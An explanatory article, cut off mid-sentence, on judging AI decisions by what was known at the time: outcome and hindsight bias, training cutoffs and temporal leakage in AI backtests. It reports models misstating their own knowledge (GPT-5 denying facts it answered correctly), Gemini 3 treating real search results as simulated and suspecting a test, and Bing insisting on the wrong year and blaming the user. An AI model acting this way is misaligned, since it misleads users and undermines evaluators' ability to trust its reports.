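# Judging AI decisions only by the information available when they were made

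## What does it mean to judge a decision by what was known at the time?

Judging a decision by the information available at the time means asking whether it was a good choice given what the decision-maker knew, and ignoring what came to light later. Juries in malpractice suits, regulators, employers and voters all face this task, and it now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) too. A language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own, may forecast an election, suggest a diagnosis, place a trade or change a piece of software. Someone usually grades the work after the outcome, when the grader may already know the result, or the test or the model may contain information about it.

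To judge a decision fairly, an evaluator has to reconstruct the agent's information set, which is everything the person or program could draw on when deciding. An agent may also have had little information because it didn't look for more, and that failure needs a separate standard.

### Good decisions and good results

Decision analysts, who study choice under uncertainty, regard a decision as a kind of bet. One of them, Ward Edwards, wrote in 1984 that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Baron and Hershey quote him in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), then test whether people outside the profession judge decisions this way.

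One of their cases concerns a 55-year-old man whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead.

Without surgery, the man can expect 10 more years. With it, he has a 92% chance of 15 more years and an 8% chance of none, an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years. If the operation killed only 2% of patients, the average would be 0.98 × 15 = 14.7 years. On years alone, surgery is better than waiting as long as the risk of death is below one in three, since 15 × (1 − 1/3) = 10, and relief from pain is a further reason to operate. Expected years are a crude measure, and a patient who dreads an early death could reasonably weigh the options differently. But these figures would be the same even if he died during the operation.

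Suppose that another operation offered the same benefit and killed 60% of patients. Its expected value would be 0.40 × 15 = 6 years, well short of the 10 that the man has without it. Setting the two operations against the two possible results gives four cases:

| | The patient lives to 70 | The patient dies in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** (8% risk, 13.8 expected years against 10) | Earned success | Bad luck |
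| **Unsound decision** (60% risk, 6 expected years against 10) | Good luck | Earned failure |

A grader who looks only at results will condemn the physician in the "bad luck" cell and praise the one in the "good luck" cell. Neither case is rare, since 8% of patients who have the sound operation die and 40% of those who have the unsound one survive.

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students two versions of the bypass case, both with the 8% risk. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The mean rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across seven such pairs of medical cases, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average. Many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the gap might have been wider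 if each student had seen only one version.

This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated decisions higher when they succeeded.

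Baron and Hershey ran another experiment, this time with money, to test whether the students had been reasoning sensibly from a thin description. A real physician sees the patient, so a death might hint at a warning sign that the vignette left out. In the new experiment, a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble, so raters already had all the relevant information. In one case, a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, a bet worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result changed the ratings even when he took the sure $200 and it didn't affect him. Raters gave that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

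Twenty students are a small sample, but larger studies have since found similar results. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the medical experiment online with 692 people, following a plan they had registered in advance. They found that outcomes affected how people rated the quality of decisions.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the bypass case to 2,058 people in the United States as part of a much longer survey. Participants who read that the operation had succeeded were told that it kills 8% of patients, while those who read that the man had died were told 2%. The successful operation was the worse gamble, at 13.8 expected years against 14.7, but it received the higher mean rating, 1.66 against 0.88 on a scale from −3 to 3. When the same people answered again about a month later, the means were 1.64 and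 1.04. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody knowingly rated the worse gamble above the better one. Still, raters who considered only the odds would have scored the failed operation at least as high as the successful one, which suggests that the outcome's effect on ratings was larger than the gap of 0.78.

The paper's appendix has life expectancy rising to 70 in both versions, but the questionnaire page for the repeat round, *Block: Outcome bias - failure*, has it rising to 75 for the man who died. With the higher figure, his operation was worth 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 expected years, which makes the raters' preference even harder to defend.

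### Hindsight bias

Participants in these experiments could read the odds. Reviewers of real decisions usually have to estimate how likely the result looked beforehand, which allows a different error. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was.

The classic demonstration dates from 1975 and is reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting the outcome, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. Three of these groups therefore read a false outcome. Everyone then estimated, in light of the passage, how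 probable each of the four outcomes had been.

Students who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Students who had read that the Gurkas won put the chance of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had read no ending, although the Gurkas did not win. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times using four events, two historical and two from psychotherapy, and made 24 comparisons between students who had read a given ending and students who had read none. In all 24, the students who had read the ending rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

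The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated this detail's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for students given no ending and 4.11 for those who had read of a Gurka victory. Anyone who reviews an agent's records after a failure is exposed to the same effect, and the one warning that proved right will stand out more than the dozen that came to nothing.

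Asking people to set the outcome aside helped little. Fischhoff told a new group to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and the average gap shrank only from 10.8 points to 9.2. In another group, which had to guess how students who hadn't been told the outcome had answered, the gap was 8.7 points.

Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists call medium-sized. Both failures also measured depressive symptoms, and they may well have used the same participants. The size of the effect in this design is less certain than Fischhoff's 24 out of 24 suggests.

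Knowing the outcome can distort a judge's verdict by changing their estimate of the odds, or it can change the verdict directly even when the odds are fixed. Baron and Hershey, who draw this distinction, also sort information by who holds it. Actor Information is known only to the decision-maker, Judge Information only to the judge, and Joint Information to both. Normally only the judge knows the outcome, so a fair review has to exclude it and recover as much of the Actor Information as possible. When the judge can't recover that information, the outcome may be legitimate evidence of what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey grant that a space-shuttle accident is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision when the judge has no other information.

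### What an AI agent has to go on

With an AI system, the outcome may be available to the system as well as to the judge. How it reached the system depends on which part of the information set contained it.

The largest part of what a model knew is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training data stop at a date called the training cutoff. The reported cutoff is the date the developer states, and the effective cutoff is the date found by testing the model's knowledge. If an event happened before the effective cutoff, the weights may already contain its result. The two dates can differ for ordinary reasons. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a reported cutoff may cover only the main stage of training, while data the developer later collects on users' preferences add a small amount of newer information.

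A model also gets information from its prompt, the text it receives along with its task. The prompt often includes standing instructions from the developer, which the user may never see. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported example from Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The model's knowledge ended in November 2024, but its standing instructions included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025. Anyone who asked that chatbot to predict the 2024 election as if it had not yet happened would have been giving it the answer.

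Many agents also save notes in one session and read them in another. If an agent worked on a case after its outcome was known and saved a note about it, the agent may read that note during a test that is supposed to be set before the outcome.

When an AI can use search or other tools, the information available to it also includes whatever those tools can return. An evaluator can restrict a search engine to pages dated before a certain day, but Paleka and colleagues warn that site owners update pages without changing their dates, and that an old article may appear beside a sidebar of current headlines.

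Finally, later information can reach the agent through its working environment, meaning the files, programs and data it works with. A programming agent asked to fix an old bug may find the eventual fix in the project's version history. The agent could also infer from smaller traces, such as an installed program's version number or the computer's clock, that the real date is later than the one assumed in the test.

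An evaluator who has kept a model's weights, its prompt and a record of what its tools returned can run the same decision again as many times as needed, changing one item at a time to see which ones affected the choice. Human decisions can't be rerun this way. A physician, for example, can't make a decision again without remembering what followed, so a review must rely on her notes and on colleagues' guesses about what she could have seen.

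Judging a model's decision by what was known at the time is straightforward when the model's training ended before the event. More often, though, an evaluator wants to know how good the newest model is, and tests it on a decision dated before its training ended. The model may then have already learned the outcome, like a physician who has read the post-mortem report and may not be able to tell which of her impressions came from it.

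### Backtests and live evaluations

Sending a model back in this way is called a backtest, or sometimes retrodiction or pastcasting. The evaluator already knows how the past events in the test turned out, but the agent must answer as if it were an earlier date, called the as-of date, using no later information. If later information reaches the agent, the test has temporal leakage, which people in finance call look-ahead bias. The alternative is a live evaluation, in which the agent answers questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet and the evaluator scores the answers once the outcomes are known.

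Paleka and colleagues call live evaluation the gold standard. No outcome can leak, provided the evaluator records each answer before the event. But the results can take months or years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A backtest gives its result immediately, so researchers can adjust a system and test it again the same day, or compare a new release with an old one on the same questions. It can also use the many questions whose outcomes are already known.

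The number of questions matters because a live evaluation removes leakage but not luck. The effect of luck is easy to see in the Brier score, the usual way to score forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

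If an event has an 80% chance of happening on all the information available, a careful forecaster answers 80%. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A reckless forecaster answers 100% and scores 0 if it happens and 1 if it does not. Four times in five, the event happens and the reckless forecaster gets the better (lower) score despite making the worse forecast, like the surgeon in the "good luck" cell.

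Over many questions of this kind, the order reverses. The careful forecaster averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and the reckless one 0.20. With nine independent questions, the reckless forecaster stays ahead only if all nine events happen, which has about a 13% chance. An average over enough questions is therefore fair evidence of how well someone forecasts, even though any single result is poor evidence.

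Averaging does not correct for leakage, however. Suppose the careful forecaster is a model whose training data included the outcomes of ten out of a hundred such questions, and it answered those ten with near certainty. Its average would drop from 0.16 to about 0.144, although it would be no better at forecasting the other ninety.

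## When does a model's knowledge end, and does the model know?

The simplest way to protect against leakage from a model's weights is to test the model only on events after its training cutoff. This requires knowing when the model's knowledge stops. The developer's published date can be off by months, and the date the model gives when asked can be off by years.

### What a published cutoff covers

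Developers publish cutoffs to warn users. In *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic lists a month for each model and cautions that the model may be wrong about anything later. Paleka and colleagues point out that these dates aren't meant to help researchers separate training data from test questions, so a model may have seen data from after its published cutoff. Newer facts can also come in through fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model on further examples, or through the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Some companies, including Mistral, publish no cutoff.

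Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". They can differ because people keep writing about an event for months or years, so data that stop in July contain little about June. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025 but gives February 2025 as the reliable date. If an evaluator relied on the February date and tested the model on events from March onward, the test would include five months that the training data cover.

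Paleka and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for knowledge from after its stated cutoff. OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as October 2023, and the model gave the same date when asked. They asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added a system prompt stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on November 15 in San Francisco. That date became public only on November 8, after the documented cutoff.

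They don't treat this as proof of leakage. The press was already discussing a November visit in October, and the model could have guessed the 15th as the most likely day. The example is better evidence that a model's denial is only a weak sign that it lacks the information. The model first answered as if it didn't know, but adding one sentence to the prompt changed its answer.

The safest boundary for a model's knowledge is its release date. Developers rarely change the weights of a released version, and nobody can train a model on events that haven't happened yet. However, a company can update the system prompt at any time to give the model newer information. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) adds that the release date is less reliable for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers, presumably because they can't check that the weights have stayed the same.

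Evaluators have fewer test questions if they only use events after a model's release date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists January 2026 for both of that model's cutoffs and June 9, 2026 for its release, so starting at the release excludes more than four months of events. Paleka and colleagues also consider a buffer of a few months after the published cutoff. But developers have been releasing models sooner after their cutoffs, so such a buffer may end close to the release date anyway.

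### How researchers measure the effective cutoff

The alternative is to test the model directly. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version. Perplexity is low when the model predicts a text easily, often because its training data contained something similar. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

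The method returned March 2020 for models trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from that month. It returned 2019 for RedPajama, whose training data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use. New editions of the archive contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. The training data may therefore contain the latest version of an article once and older versions many times.

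This matters to someone who asks for tax advice and gets last year's rules. The method is less useful for preventing leakage, because it finds the version of an article that best matches the model's knowledge, while an evaluator needs to find the newest version in the model's training data. It also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which companies with closed models often withhold.

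Pęzik and colleagues instead asked the models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average score dropped. xAI's Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 for events up to late 2024, and then its score fell sharply, in line with its published cutoff of November 2024.

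Claude Sonnet 4's score fell in two steps. It averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's published cutoff is January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model in stages, with less data for the later period. However, their results show a drop in February 2023 for thirteen models from nine companies. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training in the same month, so the cause may lie in the questions or in web data that the companies share. The low score after December 2024 is also hard to interpret, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 95% of the questions about that period, and a model trained to refuse such questions would score the same as one that had never seen the news.

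Knowledge may also end at different points for different tasks. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured the cutoff for a task in which models read US economic data and judge where the market will go next. Jia named a month, gave no other information, and asked each model 20 times what the market had done afterwards. The effective cutoff was the last month for which the model recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers, provided its recollections were right more often than chance.

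Twelve of the 15 models met that condition, and their cutoffs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of the twelve had a published date. Five of these had cutoffs three to eight months before that date, one had a cutoff that matched it, and one had a cutoff a month after it. Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff, for example, was October 2024, four months before its reliable date and nine months before the end of its training data.

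Using a single cutoff date for every model can produce a false result. Jia showed the models economic data with the dates removed and asked when the data came from. One model correctly dated 11 of 16 snapshots from after a common cutoff, which looked like good reasoning from the figures. But its own knowledge covered 9 of the 17 months in that period. For the months it could not have remembered, it was right on 3 of 8. The same mistake would spoil a statistical comparison of a model's scores before and after its cutoff.

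A measured cutoff can also fall later than the published information suggests. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models develop research ideas, lists both dates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to DeepSeek's public summary, the company collected some of the training data no later than about May 2025, while Jia's estimate is July 2025. A backtest starting in June 2025 could therefore include events already covered in the model's training data.

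In the second half of 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used verb tense as a clue to when a model's training data end. After the words "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after a year well in the future it should predict "will". The estimate is the year at which the past tense stops being more likely. Across 13 models that had not yet been fine-tuned, it was off by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.7 years for perplexity.

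Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026 in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. The facts cover month-end share prices, Federal Reserve decisions on interest rates, and monthly statistics such as inflation. A model has to choose the right value from four options, or from three for a rate decision. Many figures barely change from month to month, so the researchers removed those that a model could get right by repeating the previous value. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts. They put the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy was still above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015–2020.

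These methods disagree widely about Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models, for which the company reports a cutoff of December 2023:

| Test | Model | Estimated end of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on old Wikipedia articles (van Adrichem and colleagues, using the 2024 method) | Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 |
| Financial facts (Qian and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | Second quarter of 2021 |
| Verb tense after a year and month (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | April 2023 |
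| News questions (Pęzik and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | September 2023 |
| Recall of market direction (Jia) | Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 |

Some of the spread comes from comparing models of different sizes, but two of the rows are for the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its accuracy on financial figures faded in 2021, yet it could still answer many news questions from 2023. Qian and colleagues note that testing only after the published cutoff excludes ten quarters that follow the end of the model's financial knowledge. But an evaluator who used those quarters to test news forecasts would be asking about events covered in the model's training data.

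Each of these methods finds the point after which a model's knowledge becomes sparse, but the model may still contain some later facts. An estimate earlier than the published cutoff is therefore a poor reason to start a test before that cutoff, but a later estimate is a good reason to wait longer.

### Can a model report what it knows?

A model asked when its knowledge ends can give a much earlier date than its developer reports. When Pęzik and colleagues asked, Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year before the date xAI reports. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, gave September 2021, although OpenAI reports a cutoff in mid-2024 and the news questions pointed to September 2023.

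Qian and colleagues tested whether models can do better when asked about one fact at a time. Their first task asks only for the value, for example US inflation in June 2023. The second offers each possible value as two answers, one claiming to know it and one admitting to a guess. Half of its prompts ask the model to recall the value, and half ask for a prediction. The third task repeats the prediction prompt but tells the model to assume that today is the last day of the month before the one the value is for.

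The table shows results on the value task alongside what models claimed when asked to recall the facts. The last two columns give accuracy on that task, split by whether the model claimed to know the fact.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
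| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Alibaba's two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but did little better than chance on them. GPT-5 understated what it knew. It was nearly always right when it claimed to know a fact, but it was also right on 61% of the facts it denied knowing, more than twice the chance rate. The first two columns aren't strictly comparable, since accuracy covers the 1,340 harder facts and claims cover all 2,226. This doesn't affect the last column.

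Some of GPT-5's denials may have been reasonable. It denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 and then chose the right figure, $55.51. The wrong options typically differ from the right one by about as much as the price normally moves in a month, so a rough memory of the price could be enough to choose correctly. A rough memory is arguably not knowledge of the price, but a backtest would still count the answer as a successful forecast.

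Keeping only the questions whose answers a model denies knowing doesn't reliably exclude the ones it can answer from memory. Within the period that GPT-5's knowledge covers, it denied knowing 46% of the facts and was right on 75% of those. For facts from after that period, it denied knowing all of them and was right on 33%. Giving it a past date reduced the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

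Models can also claim knowledge of periods after their actual knowledge ends. Llama 3.3 70B claimed knowledge of the seven quarters after its accuracy dropped, up to early 2023. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims of knowledge both end in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's published cutoff of September 2024.

The researchers also tried three families of dated models, which learn only from text written before a fixed date. These are ideal in principle because their cutoffs are known exactly, but they scored between 25% and 30% both before and after their cutoffs, and many picked the first option whatever the question. With at most about 1.5 billion parameters, they appear to be too small to remember such facts. It is unclear whether a large dated model would recognize where its knowledge stops. The four larger conventional models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones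 may report their knowledge better or worse.

### What year does a model take it to be?

A model's cutoff and today's date are separate facts, and a model may be wrong about either. Besides the verb test, van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts that ask directly for the current year. They followed OLMo 2, whose training data are public, through the stages of its training.

Before fine-tuning, the smaller version of OLMo 2 gave answers that varied by about 15 years from prompt to prompt. After fine-tuning on sample instructions and replies, it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 200 added to every year in the samples, it gave 2223. The stated year comes largely from the years in the fine-tuning examples. If models learn their stated cutoffs in a similar way, that would explain why GPT-OSS-120B's stated cutoff could be off by almost three years.

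The year implied by verb tense, however, often didn't match the year given in the prompt. The researchers put a sentence stating the current year in the system prompt and tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 fine-tuned with such prompts stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs matched that year in only 1.7%. Its verbs implied a year between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt. Among nine other versions and models with up to 27 billion parameters, the best result for verbs was 53.3%, from a model that stated the year correctly every time. The study doesn't include the largest commercial models, where the gap between the stated year and the verbs may be smaller. In the models tested, a correct answer to "What year is it?" didn't mean that the rest of the output would fit that year.

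### Not knowing, not realizing it and not checking

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, Wired asked four chatbots about it and published the results in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. None could have learned of the raid in training. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Claude replied that it had no information about the raid as of its cutoff in January 2025, then searched the web and summarized the morning's news. Google's Gemini also answered correctly.

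Three things can go wrong. The model can lack the information, which was true of all four and is nobody's fault. It can fail to realize that it lacks the information, as when ChatGPT treated the absence of a report in its training data as proof that nothing had happened. It can also fail to check, though in ChatGPT's case the model itself may not have been at fault. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the article blames inconsistent decisions about when to search, which automated routing software often makes.

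The fourth chatbot, Perplexity, also denied the capture, although it is sold as a search tool. A company spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so devoted less computing power to the answer. Anyone judging a failure like this needs a record of whether search was available, whether the system used it, and which part of the system made that choice.

Gemini 3 made its best-known mistake about the date while search was switched off, so it had no way to look the date up. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried the model in November 2025, a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) recounts that the model insisted the year was 2024 and dismissed the news articles and screenshots he showed it as fabrications. Once he switched on search, it accepted the date and apologized. Some doubt was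 reasonable because a model can't verify a pasted screenshot, but it shouldn't have been certain that it was still 2024, since people always use a model after its training data end.

Even with a working search tool, a model may not accept the current date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displayed before its answers. The prompt gave the correct date and the search results were real, but the reasoning described the results as "almost certainly simulated" and took the date as a sign of a test. The final answers were nearly always sensible. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports similar reasoning from the model while it was editing a nonfiction newsletter, which it treated as fiction set in 2025. Backtests could be hard to run on such a model, because they require it to accept a false date.

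An earlier case shows that a model can have the date and still misuse it. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes a user who asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot in February 2023 where the second *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot gave the date as February 12, 2023, and the film's release date as December 16, 2022, but concluded that the film wasn't out yet. It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone was faulty. Microsoft responded that it expected mistakes during a preview. The contradiction resembles the split that van Adrichem and colleagues later found between a stated year and an implied one, although nobody has shown that it had the same cause.

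These mistakes were easy to spot because the users already knew the answer. Pęzik and colleagues describe one that would be much harder to notice. They indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older and less protective US limits and didn't warn that its information might be out of date. The European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. The model's training data couldn't have included the new rule, but the model could have warned that limits change.

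### What developers now tell models about the date

Developers try to prevent such mistakes through the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* page has described the prompt in its Claude apps as a way to give Claude current information, such as today's date. elvec1o's *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* contains a copy of the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which includes the date near the top and a new section called "search_first" ahead of all the other instructions on behavior.

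Some prompts also state particular facts, such as the line in Claude's about Donald Trump taking office. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Claude 4.6 still needed this line because its training data covered Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, and without the reminder the model would deny that he was in office. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026, because newer training data had made it unnecessary. Anthropic now lists a cutoff of June 2026 for its current models.

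The prompts for the apps don't apply when programmers connect to Claude directly through its programming interface, as most evaluators do. The same model may therefore receive the real date and recent news in the app but neither through the programming interface. A backtest run through the app could reveal the true date before the first question, while one run through the programming interface leaves the model to guess the date unless the evaluator supplies one. An outsider reviewing an answer from the app may also be unable to reconstruct everything the model was given. Anthropic publishes only one version of each current prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and Willison notes that the descriptions of the model's tools are missing.

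## Can a model be told to ignore what it knows about the future?

Researchers who can't limit a test to events after a model's release often add an instruction to the prompt, such as "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023". This is called simulated ignorance. If it worked, evaluators could build backtests from any period. So far, such instructions have usually reduced leakage without eliminating it.

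### COVID-19 in 2019

In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 70B the text of Zoom's September 5, 2019 earnings call with investors and asked it to predict the company's risks for 2020. One of the risks it listed was the "COVID-19 pandemic", although nobody used that name until February 2020.

They repeated the test with 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019. Each prompt gave the date of the call and told the model to consider only information up to that point, yet 6.8% of the answers mentioned COVID-19. Without the instruction, 12.2% did, so the instruction prevented fewer than half of these mentions.

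The model also leaked knowledge of the future in ways that are harder to spot. It mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak in 8.0% of its predictions for 2020, compared with 2.2% of the predictions for 2019 that it made from calls a year earlier. When Sarkar and Vafa added "supply chain" to the search terms, the figures rose to 26.6% and 19.7%. Supply problems are an ordinary business risk, so a single answer that mentioned them would have given a reader no reason to suspect a leak.

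In another test, the model read short biographies of the two main candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives. Its instructions were to use only information from before election day. It picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, even in very close races, which researchers usually treat as unpredictable.

Removing names from the prompt didn't reliably help either. Sarkar and Vafa hid company names in excerpts, and GPT-4 could still identify the company from 70% of them. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that neither hiding identifying details nor telling models to respect past dates stopped them from recalling economic figures.

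### Withholding an answer and reasoning without it

How well a model follows an instruction to ignore later knowledge depends on the question. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models to adopt an earlier cutoff and counted how often their answers changed. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time for direct questions about later facts, such as who is president of the United States. It worked about 70% of the time for words that had changed their meaning, such as "TikTok", which a model with a cutoff around 2010 should define as the sound of a clock.

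The success rate fell to 19.2% when a later event affected the answer but the question didn't mention that event. One such question sets the cutoff at 2018 and asks when Tokyo will hold the Olympics. The right answer is 2020, the year scheduled at the time, but a model that uses its knowledge of the pandemic will answer 2021.

Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 17% or less for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

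Asking an ordinary model to reason in writing can have the opposite effect. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that GPT-4o chose the right answer to 50.5% of the indirect questions with a plain instruction, but only 25.1% when also told to think step by step. They suspect that the extra reasoning leads the model to recall later events. The best prompt had the model restate its cutoff in a sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates, which raised the score to 66.4%.

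These percentages are better for comparing prompts than for estimating how often an instruction works in general. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the indirect questions in the earlier study and 57% in the later one, where Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff.

They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, setting the cutoff up to nine years before the event. The correct answer was always no, which the model gave 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the best prompt. However, a model that denied everything would have scored 100%. A model can also use its knowledge of an event's date to work out that it should deny the event. Forecasting is harder because the model has to give the probability that a well-informed person would have given beforehand,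 and it can't work that out from knowing which answer to avoid.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, used four tasks to measure how often models let later information into their answers:

- **Share prices:** The model predicts the price of a large US technology company's shares a year ahead. A prediction within 3% of the real price counts as leakage.
- **Unexpected events:** The model gets a question about when a disaster, election result or similar event happened, with the as-of date set before it. Giving the exact date counts as leakage, so the only acceptable response is to decline.
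- **Wikipedia facts:** The model lists facts about a topic up to a given year. A fact that appears only in a later version of the article counts as leakage.
- **Research papers:** The model lists notable computer science papers published before a given date. A paper that first appeared on or after that date counts as leakage.

For share prices and events, the researchers first checked that the model could recall the answer when asked normally, since a model can't leak what it never learned. The first figure in each table cell is the leakage rate when the prompt stated only the as-of date. The second is the rate after they added an instruction not to use later information.

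| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price a year ahead | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Event a week ahead | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Event a year ahead | 12% → 4% | 28% → 2% | 86% → 72% |
| Wikipedia facts | 13% → 10% | 20% → 21% | 14% → 14% |
| Research papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

The instruction had its largest effect on share prices. GPT-4o avoided the real price, but its predictions became much less sensible. Their average distance from human analysts' forecasts grew from about $72 to $491, more than most of these shares cost at the time.

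The instruction didn't help with research papers. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn a paper's content much better than its date. Asking the models to check their own answers reduced leakage to about 40% for Claude and Gemini but left GPT-4o at 81%. All three models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

### Forecasts under simulated ignorance

If telling a model to ignore an outcome worked, its forecasts should be no better than those of a model that never learned the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models, giving each the same two groups of yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The 201 older questions resolved before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the models, so every model had probably seen the answers. The 276 newer questions resolved after January 2025,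 the latest cutoff, so no model should have seen the answers.

Each model answered under four conditions:

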